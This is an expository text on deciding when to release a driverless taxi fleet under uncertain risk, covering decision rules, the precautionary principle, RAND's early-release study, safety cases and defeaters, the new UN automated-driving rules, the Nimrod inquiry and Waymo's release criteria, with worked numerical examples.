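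Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule between expected value and worst case, which uses probabilities but gives worse outcomes extra weight. In one illustration, she squares the probability of the better outcome. With a 10% chance of a defect, the good case then counts for 81% instead of 90%, and the defective case for 19%. Full release scores 16.3 deaths, so the company should hold, although it would release under the expected-value rule. Unlike the worst-case rule, Buchak's would allow full release if the chance of a defect were low enough, in this case below about 6%.

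Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about how much extra weight to give bad outcomes when choosing for themselves. When they choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, she argues, they should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. That seems to fit a company choosing for a city's pedestrians. She also notes that caution matters less when people repeat a gamble many times, because good and bad luck average out. This averaging would help the taxi company little, because all 20,000 taxis would share any hidden defect.

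### What a first year can teach

So far the company has looked only one year ahead. Suppose the first year on the road reveals whether the software is good or defective. In the second year, the company can run all the taxis if the software is good and withdraw them if it is defective. If the company holds the taxis back in the first year, it learns nothing and holds them back again in the second.

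| Choice | Two-year deaths if good | Two-year deaths if defective | Expected deaths at a 20% chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all, then correct | 12 | 72 | 24.0 |
| Hold both years | 24 | 24 | 24.0 |
| Release a tenth, then expand or withdraw | 17.4 | 28.8 | 19.7 |

The limited release, which the expected-value rule never favoured over one year, has the fewest expected deaths over two. In the first year it leads to about 0.5 more expected deaths than holding, but in the second it leads to 4.8 fewer because the company by then knows what to do. The net reduction of 4.3 expected deaths is the value of the information. The limited release is the best of the three choices for any chance of a defect between 11% and 58%, so the engineers may be able to agree on it even if they can't agree on the probability.

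The company finds out whether the software is defective partly by counting deaths. If it is defective, the 2,000 taxis kill an average of six people in the first year, where human drivers would have killed 1.2. The count is also unreliable. Suppose the company expands the fleet if there are two deaths or fewer and withdraws the taxis if there are more. Good software would pass this test about 98% of the time, but defective software would also pass about 6% of the time, and the company would then put all 20,000 taxis on the road. Allowing for these errors raises the expected deaths from 19.7 to 20.4.

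Leading indicators, such as near misses, could show sooner, and after fewer deaths, whether the software is defective. If they did so within a month, a defective fleet would kill 0.5 people on average before the company withdrew it. Good software would reach the whole fleet 11 months earlier. The expected number of deaths over the two years would fall to 14.8, close to the 14.4 expected if the company knew the truth from the start. This works only if the near misses come from the same defect that would kill people. A defect that appears only at high speed might produce few near misses before its first fatal crash.

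The company should also ask whether it needs to test on public roads. If a year of simulation and track tests could settle the question with every taxi held back, the two-year total would be 19.2, slightly better than the limited release. The case for exposing the public to the new software therefore depends on whether the engineers could learn something from it that they can't learn any other way.

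### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator that applied this rule to the taxis could restrict the fleet before anyone had proved it dangerous.

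The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The best-known example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. In some versions, nobody may start an activity until scientists have shown that it will not cause the feared damage.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form as close to a truism but rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against risky choices forbids them all. Releasing the taxis could cause 48 more deaths than holding them, but holding them could cause 6 more than releasing them, so the strong form forbids both. Sunstein's own examples include the long testing of new medicines, which protects patients from harmful drugs but also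 keeps good drugs from patients who need them.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and ignore others. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so deaths caused by a new machine seem worse than deaths it might have prevented. They also worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. On this account, someone who says precaution obviously means holding the taxis back is overlooking the 12 people human drivers kill.

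Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form doesn't have to forbid anything outright. In his version, regulators restrict a product that poses a serious threat by default, but its maker can get the restriction lifted by justifying the risk, for example by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs. The principle therefore leaves room for trade-offs. Sachs points out that the United States already approves medicines this way. He also argues that the burden of proof gives companies a reason to investigate their products' dangers before anyone is hurt.

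For the taxis, the burden of proof could decide the outcome. Suppose everyone accepts the expected-value rule, but the evidence shows only that the chance of a defect is between 5% and 30%. The company cannot show that the chance is below 1 in 9, and the regulator cannot show that it is above 1 in 9, so whichever has the burden of proof will fail. European approval rules put much of this burden on the manufacturer, while American recall rules put it on NHTSA. Sachs's version of the precautionary principle avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, but a burden that nobody can meet without large-scale driving amounts to a ban. Sachs accepts that the principle should not govern every risk.

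### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where worst-case reasoning seems sensible. According to Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner's rule recommends a precaution under four conditions:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.
- The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
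- Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

Holding back 20,000 taxis fails the third condition, because it could lead to six more deaths a year. Smaller precautions might pass. Suppose an engineer suspects that the software misreads the barriers on one bridge, but nobody knows how likely that is. If taking another bridge adds a minute to the journey, the company should send its taxis that way until someone has checked the software.

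Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the answer is obvious under almost any rule. The conditions remove the difficult trade-offs, so they give little guidance when a precaution is expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's attempt to find a central version of the precautionary principle. It argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation fits people's intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

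Steel proposes proportionality, meaning that the precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. This requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

The rule "Avoid any choice that could lead to deaths" fails the consistency test because it forbids both holding and release. "Avoid any choice that could more than double the present number of deaths" is a better rule because it forbids full release, which could lead to 60 deaths, but allows both holding and the limited release. If the software is good, holding leads to six deaths and the limited release to 5.4, so the limited release is more efficient.

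This answers Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids everything, but much of the decision now depends on the wording. "Avoid any choice that could raise the number of deaths" is also consistent, and it permits only holding. Steel's most basic requirement is that uncertainty must not justify inaction against a serious threat. If road deaths count as such a threat, the requirement weighs against the stricter wording, under which the company might wait forever for evidence that only a release could provide. The requirement doesn't determine whether the limit should be 2 or 1.25 times the present number of deaths, and the limited release would fail under the lower limit.

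### Looking back from each possible future

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, suggests a test he calls hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine each way a choice could turn out and judge the choice from that point. They must judge it by the values and information they had when they chose. This differs from asking what they would regret. A factory owner whose fire alarm never rang can still defend buying it, because there might have been a fire.

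For each option, the company looks for the future in which that option would be hardest to defend. It then picks an option that is acceptable in every future. If there isn't one, it picks the option whose worst case is least unacceptable.

Full release is hardest to defend in the future where 60 people die. The company could explain that it had estimated a 10% chance of a defect, and that release therefore minimised expected deaths. Hansson observes that companies hardly ever defend themselves this way after an accident. They either admit that they should have done more or blame someone else, and investigators ask how to prevent the next accident, not whether the risk was reasonable to take.

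If the company holds the software back, the hardest outcome to defend is that the software was good all along. The company could defend a year's delay if it had spent the year testing, but five years of delay with no plan for finding out whether the software was good would be much harder to defend. If the company chooses the limited release, the hardest outcome to defend is that the taxis kill six people. Its defense would depend largely on how closely it had watched the taxis and how quickly it had stopped them.

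The test does not produce a number, and people with different values will reach different answers. It could also favour holding for a bad reason, because it is easier to imagine facing the family of someone a taxi killed than the family of someone it would have saved. Hansson's procedure, however, requires the company to consider both families.

### Options that work across many models

Robust decision-making lets analysts compare plans without agreeing on a best estimate of the future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes how analysts run a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and record how each plan performs. They then look for what distinguishes the futures where a plan works from those where it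 fails, and use this to improve the plan.

A small version for the taxis needs only six futures. The numbers below are the extra deaths over two years compared with the best choice in hindsight. As before, a company that releases the taxis learns the truth after one year, and a company that holds them back does so for both years.

| How the software turns out | Release all | Release a tenth | Hold |
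|---|---|---|---|
| 90% safer than human drivers | 0 | 9.7 | 21.6 |
| 50% safer | 0 | 5.4 | 12 |
| 10% safer | 0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Twice as dangerous | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Five times as dangerous | 48 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Ten times as dangerous | 108 | 10.8 | 0 |

Suppose the company decides that up to 10 extra deaths would be tolerable. Full release meets this limit in three of the six futures, holding meets it in four, and the limited release meets it in five. The limited release fails only when the taxis are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, so the analysts would try a smaller one. Releasing 1,600 taxis instead of 2,000 keeps the extra deaths below 10 in all six futures.

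The result depends on which futures the analysts include. In all six, a dangerous defect becomes apparent within a year. If a fivefold defect stayed hidden and the company then expanded to the full fleet, there would be 52.8 extra deaths, more than if it had released all the taxis at the start and corrected the problem after a year. The analysts also have to choose the limit of 10 deaths, which is a moral judgement about how much risk to accept.

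### "The Enemy of Good"

The best-known study of when to release driverless cars, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), also ran a model across many possible futures. It compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

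RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035. They are already common when the late-release cars go on sale five years later.

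The short-term result is slightly weaker. The study, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, found that early release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" rather than all of them.

The model's users supply the assumptions, including how fast people buy driverless cars, how much more they travel, how quickly both driverless and ordinary cars become safer, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road. The model calculates what follows from these assumptions, and Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that it does not predict any of them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study.

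One important assumption is that driverless cars improve mainly by driving a lot on public roads. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could match early release if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they considered this implausible. It seems more plausible now, because Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers even though its fleet drives less than 0.01% of American miles. But Waymo's cars work only in selected areas, and the study was about cars that anyone could buy.

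The study also assumes that a car released as 10% safer really is 10% safer. It leaves out the possibility, included in the taxi example, that the software is defective. If good software prevented only 10% of deaths in that example, full release would result in 10.8 deaths a year when the software was good, and it would be better than holding only if the chance of a defect that raised deaths fivefold were below 1 in 41. Yet Kalra and Paddock had calculated a year earlier that demonstrating even a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles of driving. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

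This weakens the case for releasing a barely better car everywhere at once more than it weakens the case for starting early. In RAND's early-release scenario, the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of traffic, so a hidden defect would at first affect few of the miles driven. If someone monitors the cars for defects and can withdraw them, RAND's policy begins to resemble the limited release.

Using the average crash rate as the benchmark is another weak point. Goodall (2021) describes a car that crashes at that rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober", so a car that is 10% better than average might still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

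### Consent, trust and causing deaths

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, object that driverless cars shift risk to people who may not have agreed to bear it. Informed consent requires an accurate idea of the danger. Menon and Alexander suggest that the people most inclined to think driverless cars safe may also bear more of the risk, because they have less economic power. The developers make the driving decisions but do not face the consequences.

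Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and requiring everyone's individual agreement would ban all cars. The objection is stronger as a demand for honest information about the risk and for public approval through an elected government or a regulator. It doesn't show that holding the taxis back is fairer to the people human drivers will kill.

Menon and Alexander also argue that a driverless car may need to do more than match human drivers. A person in a crash has a fraction of a second to react, while engineers have time to decide in advance how the car will behave, so they should be able to do measurably better.

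Public trust could change how many lives each choice saves. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose that, in the two RAND futures, a backlash against early release would end driverless cars for good, so that they saved nobody, while late release carried no such danger. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash were above 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars, that chance would have to be even higher for late release to save more lives. The chance is hard to estimate from crash rates. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Inherent Risk* that a system can meet its risk criterion without winning public acceptance.

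The remaining objection is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most people accept some version of this and would judge a murderer more harshly than someone who failed to attempt a rescue. Some of the six people killed by good taxis would not have been among the 12 killed by human drivers, so the company would cause some deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

However, even a moderate version of this view can block software that would save lives. If the company counted each death its taxis caused as twice as bad as one it failed to prevent, it would have no reason to release software that it knew would halve the number of deaths. If the software would cut deaths by 10%, an extra weight of just over 11% would block its release.

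The distinction also applies differently to regulators. Steel points out that an agency that imposes a regulation is acting rather than standing by. If it bans taxis that would have saved lives, it is partly responsible for the resulting deaths. The company may therefore have a reason to hold back that the regulator can't use to justify a ban.

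## Building a safety case and trying to break it

By this point the taxi company has a rule for acceptable risk, a list of hazards, precautions and some test results. A regulator who received these as separate reports would struggle to see what was missing, so the company combines them into one argument, called a safety case, which covers a stated use in a stated environment.

Claims are statements that can be true or false, such as "the taxis brake for pedestrians at night". Evidence consists of observations, such as test results and road records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and why those support the claims above them. Assumptions are claims that the company relies on without supporting them.

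Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with one top claim and the evidence at the ends of the branches. The two main notations differ mostly in vocabulary. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the terms "claim" and "argument" where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses "goal" and "strategy". Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument. The notations followed in the 1990s.

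### A small case for the fleet

Suppose the 500 taxis drove 25 million miles in their first year, with no deaths and five reported injuries. Human drivers would have caused about 19 injuries over the same distance. The company's top claim is that, within their operating domain, the taxis cause fewer injuries and fewer deaths than human drivers would.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
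| The design keeps each hazard within its limit | Hazard analyses, and 300 staged tests with a pedestrian dummy and no serious impact | The engineers have found the hazards that matter |
| The taxis stay inside their operating domain and stop safely if they can't | Tests with failed sensors and simulated snow | The sensors detect bad weather in time |
| The taxis do less harm on the road than human drivers | Five injuries and no deaths in 25 million miles | Deaths fall along with injuries |

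Methods such as SACE help produce the evidence for the first two rows. The argument is weakest in the third row, because the top claim is about deaths and most of the evidence is about injuries.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe takes the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides by the sum of the two. A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, and a result near 0 means it is almost worthless. A year without deaths has a 74% chance if the taxis are as safe as human drivers and a 55% chance if they are twice as dangerous, so it scores only 0.15. The injury record scores almost exactly 1, because five injuries or fewer would have a 65% chance if the taxis injured a quarter as many people as human drivers, but a chance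 of about 1 in 8,000 if they injured just as many.

Strong evidence can still support the wrong claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from the Second World War, when the American military asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. All these planes had survived, so the holes showed where a plane could take damage and still get home, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the holes were not. Without that reasoning, the counts would have seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The company's 300 staged tests need similar care, because they measure how a taxi responds to a dummy on a track, and the engineers have to justify separately what that implies for people on a city street.

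### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or a step of the argument, in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound. A reviewer of the small case might raise these:

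| Defeater | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two taxis kept driving through a snow shower in March | Rebutting | The logs confirm it. The company tightens the weather limit and repeats the tests |
| All 300 staged tests used an adult-sized dummy in daylight | Undermining | The test records confirm it. The company runs new tests at night and with a child-sized dummy |
| The injury count leaves out people who felt pain days later | Undermining | The company checks insurance claims, finds nobody missing and dismisses the objection |
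| Fewer injuries may not mean fewer deaths | Undercutting | The company can neither confirm nor dismiss it |

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a claim with an unanswered objection, or "open defeater", counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. One such objection can therefore leave the whole safety case unsupported. The developers can refute the objection, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt.

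Developers may accept a doubt only if the risk of being wrong about it is below a set threshold. Small doubts can also add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that 10 doubts of one kind might be acceptable but not 100. If each small doubt about the taxis added 0.001 deaths a year to the estimated risk, ten would add 0.01 and a hundred would add 0.1, a third of the total for human drivers.

The doubt about deaths is too large to accept in this way. After one death-free year, the fleet's death rate could still be up to ten times the human rate. The company could look for better evidence, or keep the taxis on slower streets, where a crash is less likely to kill. It could also narrow the top claim to "fewer injuries than human drivers" and state that the effect on deaths is unknown, so that whoever signs the release decision knows what they are accepting.

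*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do to the argument. These records matter most when the company dismisses a defeater, because reviewers need to check why. For the injury count, the card would include the assumption that injured people make insurance claims. If that stopped being true, reviewers would know to reopen the question. The paper also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For instance, a team could make a weak case look well tested by filling its records with objections that are easy to refute.

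Developers are poorly placed to find serious objections to their own safety case because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Competent outside reviewers help, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they usually take part only periodically, and mostly towards the end. One remedy is to have someone write a countercase, the best available argument that the system is unsafe. Another is to use a checklist of possible objections. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) provides one based on published cases, though its usefulness to reviewers is still untested.

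### Confidence that no doubt would overturn

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, developers aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means they have looked for objections so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. They can stop looking at that point without being certain, because the method allows them to accept small doubts.

The method requires each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In many safety cases the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. The small case has this gap because even if the design controls every hazard on the list, a hazard that is not on it could still make the taxis dangerous. To close the gap, the company has to add a side-claim that the list is complete and support it.

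Writing the side-claim down is useful because reviewers can challenge it directly, but supporting it is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That may be enough for a reactor's shutdown system, which has a fairly limited job, but it is much weaker support for a system operating on city streets, where rare hazards may number in the thousands. They also write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, which nobody has of a large neural network. Their 2024 paper is mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls, and they discuss machine learning elsewhere.

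So a driverless taxi probably can't meet the standard in full today, but the company can still use the method to find which parts of its argument lack enough evidence. Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI models too, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that developers must choose their own thresholds for how much doubt is acceptable.

### Putting one number on confidence

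Managers often want to know how confident they should be in the whole case, preferably as a percentage. The obvious method, multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim, gives a result that depends on how many sub-claims the engineers use. If the company is 90% confident in each of three independent sub-claims, it can be 73% confident that all three are true. If the engineers split the same argument into ten independent sub-claims, each again at 90%, the result falls to 35%, although the taxis are no more dangerous than before.

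In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods and showed that all of them could give implausible results. One method averages the confidence in each sub-claim, so two sub-claims at 95% and 50% give 72.5% overall. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the overall confidence to 90.9%, because the weak sub-claim now has little weight. In another method, confidence that the hazard list was complete could fall from 85% to 0.01% while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice, because the inventors had mostly offered illustrative examples rather than experiments or historical studies.

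Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplication themselves, but have dropped it for general use because it always gives very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignores how the argument works. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they propose choosing the calculation to fit each step. For example, two independent checks for the same fault should raise confidence, while two claims about different parts of the car should not. They reply to Graydon and Holloway that reviewers should calculate a number only after judging the argument sound, and that an argument with a hazard list at 0.01% would fail that test. They call the splitting example contrived because such an argument usually divides into natural parts, and because splitting one set of tests into ten would leave less confidence in each part.

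These replies mostly deal with the odd examples. They don't answer the complaint about missing validation, because the 2025 report defends the new method by reasoning and doesn't compare its results with what happened to real systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which practitioners doubted that a careful assessment could be "reduced to a number".

Putting a probability on the safety case can still show how much the decision depends on the case being right. Suppose the taxis cause 0.15 deaths a year if the case is correct and 1.5 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence in the case, the expected total is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.285 deaths, slightly fewer than the 0.3 for human drivers. At 85%, it is 0.35, which is more. The decision would depend on a five-point difference in confidence that nobody can measure, which is a good reason to work on resolving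 the doubts about the case instead of refining the percentage.

### The UN rules and UL 4600

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving, which require a safety case. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. One version is a UN Regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States, Canada and China.

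Manufacturers have four main duties under the new rules:

- They must run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life, and have it audited.
- They must show that their test methods are credible, including any simulators.
- They must write a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- They must monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events.

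According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense because a vehicle could pass any fixed set of tests and still fail in a situation they didn't cover. It also means the outcome depends heavily on how well officials can find flaws in a safety case.

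An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. Regulators have left manufacturers much freedom to define that driver. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them use data on real drivers, a list of required behaviours or a mixture, with no approach presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule using different benchmarks.

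The secretary of the working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" after the vote, but the secretary's date is more specific and he is closer to the process. Official guidance on interpreting the rules will come later, with possible adoption in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first manufacturers may have to submit their safety cases without it.

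UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, took the same general approach several years earlier. It mostly lists topics that a safety case must cover and common mistakes that it must avoid, and lets developers choose their engineering methods.

| | UN Regulation | Global technical regulation | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding in countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt | Voluntary |
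| Who reviews the case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country | An independent assessor |
| How safe the vehicle must be | As safe as a competent and careful driver | The same | The developer sets and defends the level |

UL 4600 is more useful to a team writing its case, because its long lists may remind engineers of something they had forgotten. The UN Regulation lets an official refuse approval if the case is poor. Under mutual recognition, once one country that applies the regulation approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks.

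The example company operates in the United States, where the global version is not yet binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start incorporating an adopted regulation into its own rules unless it gives notice that it can't. NHTSA is also collecting comments on new voluntary guidance from July 2026 until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter on safety cases.

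### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*).

According to the official inquiry, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work took four years and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

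His explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling it a "tick-box" exercise. The 30 years were weak statistical evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, 30 years without a particular kind of failure would by themselves give only about even odds of another 30, and wear makes an old aircraft more likely to fail. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*.

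This is confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence to support what one already believes. A team that sets out to document why its system is safe tends to collect reassuring evidence and stop there. The taxi company would make the same mistake if it treated its year without deaths as the conclusion and wrote the rest of the case to fit. An independent adviser won't correct this if the adviser also assumes the system is safe or doesn't look closely.

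A reviewer can also look for evidence carried over from an older version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a program that checks whether software has passed its tests. Its developers had validated it thoroughly, but only on the previous version of the software, and the requirements had since changed "a little". Bloomfield and Rushby scored the old results at zero because they didn't show how the program handled the changed requirements. A taxi company would make the same mistake if its safety case still cited last year's staged tests after engineers had retrained the pedestrian detector.

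A safety case that records no failures is another warning sign. Engineers who search seriously for problems will nearly always find that some claims were false and some evidence was useless. If the file contains only claims that succeeded, either nobody looked hard or somebody deleted the results, and a reviewer can't tell which. A long safety case isn't necessarily a sound one. Haddon-Cave found problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, and the first on his list was "bureaucratic length".

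### Whether safety cases make systems safer

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, which suggests that safety cases can work when done well. But this is one inquiry's judgement, made when people already knew which part of the aircraft to examine.

Comparing industries doesn't show whether safety cases prevent accidents. British offshore operators had to write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, but the government also gave the industry a new regulator, so it is hard to tell whether safety cases caused any later improvement. Airliners have an excellent safety record, although their software standard, DO-178C, mainly sets objectives for developing and checking the software and does not require a separate safety argument. A good experiment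 would compare accidents in similar systems developed with and without safety cases, but serious accidents are too rare for that to be practical.

Researchers could more easily test whether the method helps people find flaws, for instance by planting errors in a design and seeing which reviewers catch them. Defeaters would be a good subject for such a trial, because Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that using them explicitly and systematically is new and that the best ways to raise and answer them need further evaluation.

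## Making the release decision

Once reviewers have challenged the safety case and the engineers have answered what they can, a few people at the taxi company must decide whether to put this version of the software on the road, as they must for every update. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes this decision. Zoox, another robotaxi company, has also published a safety framework, but InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* mentions only its three broad pillars (hardware, software and operations) and no criteria for release.

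### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria. Six concern how the car will probably drive, five concern how well engineers have dealt with faults and threats, and one concerns what happens after release.

| Subject | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids crashes that other people start as well as a reference driver would |
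| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in normal driving |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
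| Driving | High severity | Performance where a crash would injure someone badly, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Faults and threats | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and checked the fixes |
| Faults and threats | Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and the risk from each |
| Faults and threats | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
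| Faults and threats | Risk management | Whether each risk above "very low" has been reviewed, approved and resolved on time |
| Faults and threats | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| After release | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers and suspend the service |

One benchmark for collision avoidance is an imaginary driver who is always sober and watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Reviewers compare the self-driving car with this benchmark in each scenario and then grade groups of scenarios, so a car can do worse than the benchmark in a few and still pass. The predicted crash rate combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how those events might have ended.

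### Targets before results

Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before each evaluation cycle. Suppose the taxi company requires its taxis to complete 300 staged pedestrian tests without a serious impact, and two occur. The 95% upper bound on the chance of serious injury is then about 2.1% per event instead of 1%. Because the target was fixed beforehand, the team has to report a miss and argue for an exception. If the team could choose its target afterwards, someone would point out that both impacts were unusual and that two in 300 is still very good.

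Three tiers of people set the targets and then judge the results. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes its target and later writes and presents a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the proposals and, after the tests, drafts a recommendation covering all twelve criteria. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process.

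At Waymo, a separate team writes the safety case. Its leaders are certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods that the case describes. The owners of those methods check the case for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This guards against the confirmation bias that ruined the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, though everyone involved works for Waymo.

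### Approval with conditions

The Safety Board also decides how a release may be used. It can exclude a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, from the operating domain. It can spread the rollout over time, limit the total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities.

A mileage cap limits the harm a bad version can do before anyone notices. Suppose the taxi company has a new version for its 500 taxis, and the engineers' worst credible guess is that a defect makes it five times as dangerous as human drivers. That would mean 6 deaths and about 385 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

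| Miles allowed before the next review | Expected deaths if defective | Expected injuries if defective |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.012 | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| 25 million (a full year) | 1.5 | 96 |

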